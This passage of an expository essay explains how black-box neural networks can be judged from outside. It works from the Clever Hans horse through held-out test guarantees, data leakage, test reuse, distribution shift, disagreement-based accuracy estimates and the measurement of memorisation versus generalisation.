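# Spurious and generalisable patterns in black-box models: what can be judged without understanding the model's internals

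## Black-box models and what can be learned about them from outside

A black-box model is one whose users can observe its inputs and outputs but do not understand how it works. Neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and automatic X-ray readers, are the usual example. A correct answer from such a model may come from a pattern that holds in new cases, from stored training examples, or from a coincidence in those examples. People try to find out which by testing the model from outside. Psychologists faced a similar problem before neural networks existed, and their best-known case concerns a horse called Clever Hans.

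### Clever Hans

Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin. Von Osten spent four years teaching him arithmetic with balls on a counting frame, rewarding right answers with bread and carrots. By 1904 Hans was doing sums, spelling words and working out the weekday of a given date, mostly by tapping a hoof. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, which seemed to rule out a trick. That September thirteen people investigated, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. At one point they watched different parts of von Osten's body, with one person assigned to the head, another to the right hand and so on, but nobody saw a signal.

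Oskar Pfungst, who worked at Stumpf's institute, found the solution. He ran the decisive tests in October and November 1904 and published the full account in German in 1907. As he explains in *Clever Hans* (1911), the English edition, he first varied what the questioner knew. When Pfungst showed the horse number cards, Hans tapped the number correctly in 98% of 42 trials if the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials if nobody present could see it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right, compared with 29 out of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the answers.

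So the horse needed something from the questioner, and Pfungst used blinders to test whether it was something visible. Hans answered 89% of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner, and 2 of 35 when he could not. An earlier test with smaller blinders gave unclear results, because in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered 72% of those correctly, so anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans did not need to see. An outside test can mislead in this way whenever it only partly removes what it is supposed to remove.

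Pfungst then watched the questioners. When they asked a question, they bent forward very slightly, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, their heads jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were making these movements. To check, Pfungst made them on purpose. He asked for 3 plus 4 and stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, and Hans stopped at 14.

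None of this required any knowledge of the horse's brain. Pfungst could say what Hans responded to, and could predict and even dictate his answers in situations that nobody had tried before. How Hans picked up a movement that trained observers had missed remained unexplained, but why he had learned to do so was easier to guess. In his report of December 1904, Stumpf suggested that Hans had learned it because he got a carrot for every correct answer, however he had arrived at it.

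### How a network learns

The training of a neural network has the same feature. A network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, and it turns an input (the pixels of an X-ray, say) into an output ("pneumonia"). Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, describes training as an automated search for a function f̂ that approximates the unknown function f behind the data. The developers supply an example together with its correct answer. The network computes an output, and a "loss function" L measures how far off it is. A procedure called back-propagation then works out, for every weight, which small change would reduce the loss, and the training program makes those changes. It does this over and over, across all the examples. The quantity it tries to bring down is the risk:

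R(f̂) = E[ L( f̂(X), Y ) ]

Here X is an input, Y is its correct answer, and E is the average over the distribution, meaning the source of the examples and how often each kind occurs. Nobody has the whole distribution, so the program uses the average over the available examples instead.

The loss depends only on the network's output and the correct answer, so two networks that produce the same outputs for different reasons get the same loss.

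A feature is a property of an input that a model may respond to, such as a shadow on a lung, a metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, or a word in a sentence. A pattern is a regularity in the data that a model uses to produce its outputs, for instance that X-rays with a certain marker usually come from patients with pneumonia. In the horse's case, the feature was the jerk of the head, and the pattern was that the horse got a carrot when it stopped at the jerk.

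### Readable and still opaque

A network is a black box because people cannot interpret its weights in terms of the subject it models. Some owners also keep their networks secret, but that is a separate matter. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, even if there are billions, and can recompute any answer by hand given enough time. Duede grants that a network is fully transparent in this mathematical sense. But a weight of 0.37 between two units deep in the network does not correspond to anything a radiologist would recognise.

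The standard definition of opacity comes from the philosophy of computer simulation. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person, and a model can be opaque to the hospital staff who use it and somewhat less so to the engineers who built it.

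Philosophers have found two faults with the definition. First, it fits almost anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026) observes that the way books are bound is also opaque to many people. Humphreys's stronger, "essential" kind of opacity is partly an answer to this. Second, it is unclear which elements are relevant. Beisbart argues in *Opacity thought through* (2021) that if the elements are large, such as the whole solution of an equation at one moment, a scientist can know quite a lot about them, but if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. He proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This seems to fit neural networks better, because their individual steps are trivial and the difficulty is in understanding their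 combined effect.

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel argues that scientists, programmers and the public all need transparency, and distinguishes three levels at which a system can be transparent.

One level of understanding a model is knowing its algorithm, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. For example, a perceptron, a very simple network from 1958, adds up its weighted inputs and returns 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. If it has two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, both weights are 1 and the threshold is 1.5, it returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the rule is AND. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 changes the rule to OR.

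Another level is knowing the structure, meaning how the code carries out the rule. Cosmologists working on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and, by comparing the results, found coding errors that their field had not noticed. They knew what the software was meant to compute, but the errors were in how it did so.

The last level is the run, one execution of the program on particular hardware and data. Cosmic rays can flip single bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope and corrupt its measurements, and no one could ever discover this by reading the program.

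A person can understand any of these levels without the others. With a large network, the main missing level is the algorithm, because the rule came out of training rather than from a programmer. Creel accepts that someone could trace an image through the thousands of units of a small enough network and predict its answer, yet still not know why it gave that answer or how much each unit contributed. Duede counts the structure as missing too, which is reasonable, since it is hard to say how the weights carry out a rule that nobody can state. Structural understanding of a model therefore means knowing both which rule it follows and how its parts carry that rule out.

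People disagree about whether they need to understand a model's internals before they trust it. The philosophers Durán and Formanek hold that they do not. On their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls computational reliabilism, a process that mostly yields true results justifies belief in those results, and all the evidence of its reliability can come from outside the process. Critics reply that software errors are not randomly distributed, so a good record on a sample of cases may be weak evidence about the rest, and nobody can test every path through a program that has more than a hundred million of them. The case of the horse Hans gives the critics some support. He had an excellent record with his usual questioners, and he would have kept it on any sample of questions, however large, as long as he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer.

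### Kinds of access

A tester's options depend on what the model's owner allows. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) that outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models could often only send queries and examine the outputs, sometimes including the model's written-out reasoning, and that they had days rather than weeks for the work.

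*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) likens access to answers alone to crash-testing a car, whereas someone who has the weights can also inspect every part. There are stages in between. A tester may see the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, which show whether "pneumonia" was a near-certainty or a close call. A tester may be able to train the finished model further on new examples, which engineers call fine-tuning, or to train a fresh copy from the start on altered data. And some testers can record activations, the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input. (Weights stay the same from one input to the next; activations change.)

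Access to the training data provides information about the model's history, such as whether a test question was among the training examples or whether all the pneumonia X-rays came from one hospital. It cannot by itself show what the model learned from those examples, since, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the same data can produce many different models. The thirteen investigators of 1904 faced a similar limitation. Several of them had studied how von Osten taught his horse, and their report cited the method's resemblance to elementary school lessons among its grounds for excluding the familiar kinds of unintentional signal. But the horse had learned something other than arithmetic from its arithmetic lessons.

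Writers usually label kinds of access to a model by colour, but they define the labels differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "grey-box" for a limited view of a model's inner workings, which may include some activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to the logs, prompts and records around a model, but none of its internals. The second paper also counts training data as "white-box" access, while the first puts it in a separate category, "outside-the-box".

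What people can judge without understanding a model depends less on what they have access to than on what they do with it. An outside test is any test that uses the model's outputs, retrains the model, or trains it further, without interpreting its internals.

| Access | What a tester does with it | Label in Casper and colleagues | Outside test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Chooses inputs and reads the outputs | Black-box | Yes |
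| Probabilities | Sees how strongly the model favours each answer | Grey-box | Yes |
| Training data | Looks for test questions and coincidences in it, then designs tests | Outside-the-box | Yes |
| Further training | Trains the finished model on new examples and compares its answers before and after | White-box | Yes |
| Retraining | Trains a new copy on altered data and compares the answers | No separate label | Yes |
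| Activations | Interprets the internal numbers to work out the rule | Grey-box or white-box | No |

Further training counts as an outside test even though it alters the model's weights, because the tester does not have to know what any of the weights does. The tester still judges the model by its answers, as Pfungst would have judged Hans if he had given the horse a month of new lessons and then repeated the number cards.

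### Three explanations of a right answer

Suppose the horse Hans taps seven times when someone asks for 3 plus 4. He may be able to add, in which case he has learned a pattern that carries over to sums he has never met. Generalisation means correct performance on cases that were not in the training data. Hans may instead have memorised the answer to that sum from his lessons. Memorisation means correct performance on an example that depends on that example having been in the training data. Or he may stop tapping when the questioner's head goes up. The head movement is a spurious pattern, one that predicts the answer in the data at hand for reasons unconnected with what the learner is meant to detect. A network that labels an X-ray correctly could likewise have found signs of the disease, memorised that image, or picked up the hospital's marker, and a single network may do each of these on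 different images.

Von Osten did consider memorisation. Hans could solve new problems, and there were too many possible combinations of numbers for him to have practised each one. Von Osten took this as proof that Hans had grasped the meaning of number. He was right that the horse had not stored the answers. But the head movement worked just as well for new sums as for old ones, and for strangers as well as for von Osten, so he could not tell from success on new questions whether Hans was following it or doing arithmetic. Stumpf thought it a pity that von Osten had never tried a question far beyond the lessons, such as the cube root of 729. If Hans had promptly tapped nine, that would have suggested he was not working out the answer himself.

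## Generalisation: what a test on unseen data proves

Von Osten's new sums were an informal version of the standard test for a neural network. Before training, the developers set aside a test set of examples with known answers, called held-out data. After training, they count how many the model gets wrong. Success on the training examples would prove much less, since a large enough network can learn even randomly assigned answers.

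The usual definition of generalisation error is the expected error on new draws from a stated distribution. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write it as

L_D(f) = E[ 1{ f(X) ≠ Y } ]

This is the risk from the previous section, taken over the distribution D, with every mistake counted equally. The bracket equals 1 when the model f answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, so L_D is the share of wrong answers across D. A model's error depends on the distribution, so any claim about the error has to name the distribution. For example, a model may get 5% of X-rays wrong at one hospital and 30% at another.

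### The guarantee

Suppose a tester takes a finished model and draws n new examples independently from D. Let Z₁ be 1 if the model gets the first example wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and so on up to Zₙ. Each Z has mean L_D, and the measured error L_S is the average of the Zs. Pollsters face the same problem: how far can the average of a sample lie from the average of the population? In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit:

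P( |L_S − L_D| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The proof is short. Take first the chance that the measured error is too high by ε or more.

1. For any positive number t, this happens exactly when exp(t·Σ(Zᵢ − L_D)) is at least exp(tnε). A quantity that is never negative reaches a given value with a probability of at most its mean divided by that value. So the chance is at most exp(−tnε) times the mean of exp(t·Σ(Zᵢ − L_D)).
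2. Because the draws are independent, that mean is a product of n separate means, one for each example. Hoeffding showed that each of them is at most exp(t²/8) for any quantity that lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most exp(−tnε + nt²/8).
3. Choosing t = 4ε makes this as small as possible and gives exp(−2nε²). The same argument covers a measured error that is too low, which is where the factor of 2 comes from.

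To get a margin that holds with 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2n )

With 10,000 examples this is √(3.69/20,000), or 0.0136, so the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error. The margin shrinks only with the square root of n, so with 100 examples it is 13.6 points. Hoeffding's formula gives a slightly wider margin than necessary because it holds for every possible error rate. Recht and colleagues used an exact method for right-or-wrong answers and got a margin of at most 1 point for 10,000 examples.

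The proof uses only the model's right and wrong answers. It doesn't depend on the model's weights, how many there are, or the rule the model follows, so the margin of error is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a table of stored answers. Someone who knows nothing about a black-box model's internals can therefore use a held-out test to estimate how often the model will be wrong, and how far off that estimate might be.

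The guarantee extends to comparisons between models. If a tester fixes 1,000 models in advance and runs them all on the same examples, the chance that at least one measurement is off by ε or more is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single model. The 2 in the formula becomes 2,000, and with 10,000 examples the margin grows from 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points. For a million models, it would be 3.0 points.

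All this holds only if the test examples played no part in building the model, they come from the distribution that the claim is about, and nobody has used the test results to choose or adjust the model.

### Leakage

Test examples are no longer unseen if information about them gets into the training, a problem called data leakage. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) defines leakage as a spurious relationship between the inputs and the answer that comes from how the data was collected, sampled or prepared. Leakage usually inflates the test score, because the test set contains a relationship that doesn't exist in the world.

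Some of the eight types of leakage are textbook errors: the researcher has no separate test set, prepares the data before splitting it, selects features using all of it, or leaves duplicates on both sides of the split. In another type, the model uses a feature that gives away the answer, as when a model for predicting high blood pressure had access to whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In the remaining three, the test examples come from earlier dates than the training examples, come from the same patients, or are an unrepresentative selection, as when a study of autism left out the borderline cases. These last three types break the second condition as much as the first.

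Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews from 17 scientific fields that together identified 294 papers affected by leakage. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts can't be used to estimate how common leakage is, because the reviews were not a random sample of research and most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

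Kapoor and Narayanan checked the code of 12 papers that predicted civil wars, used a held-out test and shared everything needed to repeat the analysis. Four of the papers claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. Only those four contained leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected it, the complex models' advantage vanished in three papers and nearly vanished in the fourth, where the lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) Another of the 12 papers had no leakage, but its test set contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and its AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

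Two studies from 2026 measured how much each mistake adds to a model's test score. Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, ran 600 pairs of experiments on eight datasets, where the two experiments in each pair differed only in whether they included a given mistake. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, ran similar comparisons on 2,047 datasets. Both studies used tabular data and mostly simple models, so the effects may differ in size for neural networks that process images or text.

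| Mistake | AUC points added, Sharma | AUC points added, Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the features using test data as well | about 0 | about 0 |
| Selecting features using the test answers | 1.9 | about 0; 1.8 with many features per example |
| Copying test examples into the training data | 1.5 | over 7 at the extreme |
| Picking the best of several models by test score | not tested | 4.0 |
| Reporting the best of ten random starts | not tested | 4.5 |

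Sharma added at least 150 columns of pure noise to each dataset, which makes feature selection more likely to pick up coincidental patterns and may explain why the studies seem to disagree about its effect. The effect of copied examples depends on the model. In Sharma's experiments, copied examples added 2.6 points for random forests, which can single out individual examples, and 0.7 points for logistic regression.

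Sharma also added a meaningless categorical feature to each dataset and replaced each category with the average answer of its examples, computed before the split. If a category has only two members, each example's own answer makes up about half of that average. The useless feature then raised the AUC of logistic regression by 5.9 points, compared with 0.6 points when categories had fifty members.

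A mistake that has little effect on average can still matter in a particular case. One of the four civil-war papers filled in missing values for the training and test data together, and correcting this error removed the complex model's lead. Sharma found no benefit on average from a mistake of this general kind, though he tested only a version that used column medians.

One remedy is to let somebody else keep the test set, as the organisers of modelling competitions do, but this fails if the test is public and the training data come from the internet. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that up to 10% of the images in popular benchmarks had leaked into the large collections used for training. Published exam questions leak into the training data of language models in the same way.

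### Using a test more than once

A test set can become unreliable with reuse, even if it is never used for training. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a held-out estimate is valid because the model is independent of the held-out examples. Once a developer changes the model in response to its score, the new model depends on those examples. Correcting for the number of models tested does not solve this, because the developer did not choose them all in advance.

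The effect can be large. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 models that guess at random. Each model has a true accuracy of 50%, and all their test scores will very probably fall within 2.3 percentage points of that, which is the margin the guarantee gives for models fixed in advance. The person then reverses the answers of every model that scored below 50% and combines all 1,000 by majority vote. The combined model will score about 60% on the test but will still get 50% on new questions. The test score is then wrong by about 10 percentage points, more than four times the margin, even though the person saw only the 1,000 scores and none of the correct answers.

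Dwork and colleagues propose a repair called Thresholdout. The analyst can work freely on the training data but can reach the held-out data only through a program, which checks whether a result on the training data roughly matches the held-out result. If the two match, the analyst learns only that. If they don't, the program releases the held-out result with random noise added. This reveals so little about the held-out data that the analyst can ask a very large number of questions before the answers become unreliable, provided that most of the questions don't turn up a mismatch.

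Roth found that picking a model by its test score, an ordinary way to reuse test data, inflated the AUC on 92% of his datasets. But the median dataset had only about 1,900 examples. The gain from picking the best random start disappeared by 5,000 examples, as one would expect if it came from luck. The gain from picking among different models never quite disappeared, which Roth attributes to real differences between the models.

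In the best-known check for test reuse, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images on which researchers had been comparing models for almost ten years. They took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet from the original sources (for ImageNet, photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period) and followed the original labelling instructions. When they ran the published models on the new images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model went from 82.9% to 72.2%.

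That looks like a decade of tuning to the test, and Roth cites it as evidence of exactly that. Recht and colleagues concluded otherwise. They split the drop into three parts: the effect of adapting to the old test, the difference between the two distributions, and chance. With test sets of this size, chance accounts for only a point or two. If adaptation explained the rest, newer models should have suffered most, since their designers had the longest history of test results to learn from. But the ranking hardly changed, and the newer, more accurate models tended to lose less. On ImageNet the results followed a line:

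new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

so each point gained on the old test was worth slightly more than a point on the new one. That leaves the difference between the distributions. Recht and colleagues could almost exactly recover the old scores by keeping only the easiest of their new images, so the new test was probably just a little harder. Their reading fits the evidence better than Roth's, at least for these two datasets. It is hardly reassuring, though. They had tried to copy a distribution as faithfully as they could, and small differences in how people selected the pictures still cost every ImageNet model more than ten points.

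### Success on other distributions

If accuracy can drop this much on a careful copy of a distribution, it could drop much more when the hospital or camera changes. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't cover such changes, because it applies only to the distribution that supplied the test. But the models in the ImageNet experiment had kept their ranking, which suggested that accuracies on different distributions are related. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared many models' accuracy on the distribution they were trained on with their accuracy on out-of-distribution examples, which come from a different source than the training data. The two accuracies rose together for ordinary photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras, and across different model designs, amounts of training data and lengths of training. The relation was weaker for some artificially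 corrupted images and for Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides from several hospitals.

Taken at face value, this means that someone choosing between black-box models could pick the one with the best held-out score, and it would also be the best elsewhere. Many researchers inferred that spurious patterns are rare in practice, since a model that gained accuracy by following them should lose it on a new distribution.

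In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets on which the models with the best scores on familiar data do worse on unfamiliar data. They also pointed out that others might have missed this because researchers commonly use the score on familiar data to decide which models to keep. On such datasets, this discards the models that do best on unfamiliar data before anyone tests them on it.

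The choice of test data can also hide a model's reliance on spurious patterns. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of a model that tells cows from camels by whether the animal stands on grass or sand. If cows in the new photographs also stand mostly on grass, the background helps on both the original and the new data, and the two accuracies rise together. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a change of distribution reveals that models rely on such a feature, and proves that the strong positive relation between the two accuracies disappears when those conditions hold. Most leading benchmarks still show that relation. By this argument, they cannot be used to find out whether a model depends on spurious patterns, because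 depending on them does not lower its accuracy there.

Average accuracy may hide failures on some cases, even when the benchmarks come from real cameras and hospitals and the background is still a good guide in most of the places where people will use the model. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,800 models trained on data from four collections to sort chest X-rays into those with and without a finding, then tested on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy on the familiar collections and accuracy on the fifth was 0.86. On 55,000 of the new X-rays, selected by the researchers, the correlation was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on the familiar collections tended to be less accurate on these.

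The researchers used the correct answers to search for that subset, so a similar search might find one in any large dataset. Several checks count against this. They used different models to select the X-rays and to measure the correlation, and the reversal also appeared when the two groups of models had different designs. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. On PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest reversed subset they found was only 6% of the images.

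Wrong labels are another possible cause, because a better model will contradict a wrong label more often. They probably don't explain most of the result, since the images that models most often got "wrong" showed a correlation near zero. The checks make a chance result unlikely, but they don't identify the feature responsible. The selected X-rays did include a higher proportion of patients with certain conditions of the lining of the lung (68%, against 61% overall).

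An average can also hide failures within a single distribution. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) reports that *MMDFND*, a fake-news detector, was right on 88.65% of posts in a Chinese dataset, but its accuracy was 97.37% on military topics and 75.00% on science. This is compatible with the held-out guarantee, which limits only the error of the average. If a group makes up 1% of the distribution, a model can get every case in it wrong and lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy. A tester who wants a guarantee for that group has to apply the formula to its members alone. A test of 10,000 cases will include about 100 of them, which brings the margin back to 13.6 points.

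It has become hard to say what counts as a different distribution for the newest models. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues repeated their test on models trained on images and text together, with no further training for the task, the reversal disappeared. For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.94. They decline to call these models robust, because the developers may have trained them on the same datasets, or both sets of X-rays may have differed equally from the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about training data from the web in general, which covers so many styles of image that a test designed to be unlike the training data may not be.

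### Estimating accuracy without labels

The direct way to learn how a model does on a new distribution is to label some examples from it and apply the guarantee again. Labels can be expensive, however, especially if they require a radiologist. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a way of doing without them for new examples from the training distribution:

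1. Train a network on the labelled data.
2. Train a second network of the same design on the same data, with a different random start or a different order of examples.
3. Give both networks new, unlabelled examples and count how often their answers differ.
4. Take that share as the estimated error rate of either network.

Earlier work had used a separate training set for each network. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) reports that when the networks share a training set, the estimate follows even small changes in error from making a network wider or deeper.

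It is surprising that this works, since two networks could easily agree on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues explain that the copies, taken together, are well calibrated. Suppose we train a great many copies and take all the X-rays for which 70% of them answer "pneumonia". The copies are calibrated if 70% of those patients have pneumonia. A copy picked at random then answers "pneumonia" for a healthy patient 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and "healthy" for a sick one 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7), so it is wrong 42% of the time. Two copies picked at random disagree when one answers "pneumonia" and the other "healthy", which also happens 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). The same holds for any other percentage, so the disagreement rate equals the error rate.

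Suppose that every copy has learned to predict pneumonia from the metal marker in the corner of the X-ray, and that a new hospital puts this marker on all its images. Every copy then predicts pneumonia for every patient. Because the copies never disagree, the estimated error is zero, but if 90% of the patients are healthy, the true error is 90%. Retraining with a different random start only removes mistakes that depend on the random start, and every copy can learn the same coincidence from the shared training data.

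The calibration assumption fails in this example, and a tester cannot check it without the labels that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Kirsch and Gal (2022) made this objection in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* and also found that calibration can get worse as disagreement increases, which is when people most need the estimate.

A later method is meant to correct for the change of distribution. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when the accuracies of many networks on the old and new distributions lie on a line, the rates at which pairs of networks agree lie on nearly the same line. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so a tester can fit the line to the agreement rates and use it to predict a model's accuracy on the new distribution from its known accuracy on the old one. If the agreement rates in the ImageNet experiment had followed the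 line that Recht and colleagues found for accuracy, the method would have predicted a score of 66.7% on the new test for ResNet-152, a network that scored 78.3% on the old one. Its score on the new test was 67.0%.

The tester can also check whether the agreement rates form a line, and distrust the prediction if they don't. This check is useful, but it relies on an observed pattern, and copies that share a shortcut might pass it. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither kind of line appears under every change of distribution. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers train once and then adjust for many tasks.

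More recent evidence is mixed. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for predicting performance on new distributions. The networks were badly calibrated on two of these distributions, one with drawings and other renditions of familiar objects and one with microscope images of cells. Simple agreement still put the models in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979, so it can be informative without calibration. But the accuracy estimates can all be far too high even when the order is correct, so a correct order isn't enough for a hospital that wants to know whether its model is right 95% or 70% of the time.

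*Exactness at Inference* (2026) gives an example of copies that agree and are all wrong, in a task simple enough to see why. The networks were trained on a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre, then had to predict it at distances outside their training data. Their predictions were far off but nearly identical. All the networks used a common type of unit whose output is made of straight segments, so beyond the data they all continued in a straight line in the same direction. The error came from a shared inductive bias, a tendency to extend limited data in one way rather than another, and not from a misleading feature in the data. Comparing the copies' answers could not have exposed this bias, so the paper suggests looking at how the network is built.

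## Memorisation and how to tell it from generalisation

Von Osten dismissed memorisation because there were too many possible sums for a horse to store. That argument does not work for a large neural network. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested how much a network can store by giving it answers that it could learn only by memorising them.

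### Random labels

"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" replaced each label in CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes, with one picked at random, so one frog might be labelled "truck" and the next "ship". It then trained standard image networks on these labels without changing any settings.

A network called Inception, trained on the true labels, classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of new ones correctly. When trained on random labels, it still matched 100% of the training labels but got only 9.78% of new images right, which is about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, a larger version matched 95.2% of about a million random labels. Training on random labels took longer than training on the true ones, but only by a small factor. The networks could also fit labels to images of pure noise.

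A network can therefore reach 100% training accuracy without learning anything that applies to new images. The result also undermined a common explanation of why networks generalise, which is that they can store too little to memorise their training data. If that were true, fitting thousands of true labels would be good evidence that a network had found a regularity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if networks could in effect learn only simple rules, random labels would have caused a high training error, and they did not. Developers also use regularisation techniques, such as penalising large weights, to discourage a network from fitting noise. Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques usually raised accuracy on new images by a few points at most. The networks generalised well without regularisation, and most could still fit random labels when it was used.

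The experiment shows that networks can memorise labels that follow no pattern, but it doesn't show that they memorise when there is a pattern to learn. When the researchers randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted all of them, and accuracy on new images fell gradually as the share of random labels rose. The networks must have both learned the real pattern and memorised the random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that even training on only random labels sometimes helps a network learn from new images later, because its weights have already adjusted to the statistics of the images.

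### Grokking

A network can also go from memorising to generalising while its training accuracy stays the same. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 49 × 2 is 98, which wraps round to 1. They used half of the 9,312 possible problems for training and the rest for testing. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the data showed that 49 comes after 48.

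The network got nearly all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps, a step being one round of small changes to the weights. On the held-out problems, it hardly improved for the first 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become nearly perfect. Training accuracy was therefore close to 100% both at 10,000 steps, when the network was little more than a table of stored answers, and at a million, when it could solve the held-out problems too.

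Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation "grokking". It typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise. With more data, the two accuracies rose together. For one formula, x³ + xy² + y, the network never generalised, even when it trained on 95% of the table. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking with images, language and molecules (*Omnigrok*, 2022), and Miller, O'Neill and Bui found it in methods as simple as linear regression (*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, 2023). They were trying to produce it, so their results don't show that it is common in the training of commercial models.

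A held-out test easily distinguishes a network that has grokked from one that has not, but it measures only an overall rate. If a network gets 100% of its training images right and 86% of new ones, it has probably memorised some of the training images, and the test does not show which ones.

### A score for memorisation

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation for one training example at a time. Let S be the training set, A the training procedure, xᵢ an input in S and yᵢ its label. Then

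mem(A, S, i) = P( h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S ) − P( h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on S without example i )

Here h is the trained network. The formula uses probabilities because networks trained on the same data from different random starts can give different answers.

Suppose 95% of networks label an X-ray correctly when it was in their training set, but only 20% do when it was not. Its memorisation score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. The other X-rays did not contain enough information to get this one right, so the networks had to store it. If the figures are 95% and 93%, the score is 0.02, and the networks would nearly always have been right without training on it. A hospital that has only one trained network would see the same correct answer in both cases. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

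The score describes a training procedure applied to a dataset, not a particular network. Its average over all the examples is expected to equal the gap between training and test accuracy. For Inception on CIFAR-10, that means an average score of about 0.14 with the true labels and 0.90 with the random ones.

Computing the score directly is impractical. A researcher would have to train millions of networks to leave out each of 50,000 examples in turn, often enough to average out chance. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) approximated the score with far fewer. For ImageNet they trained 2,000 networks, each on a random 70% of the data. Each image was in the training set of about 1,400 networks and missing from the other 600, so they could use the same networks to compare the two groups for every image. About 32% of the training images had a score of 0.3 or more.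 The images with high scores were either unusual or mislabelled.

### How memorising can help

These images were useful. Removing all of them from the training set lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

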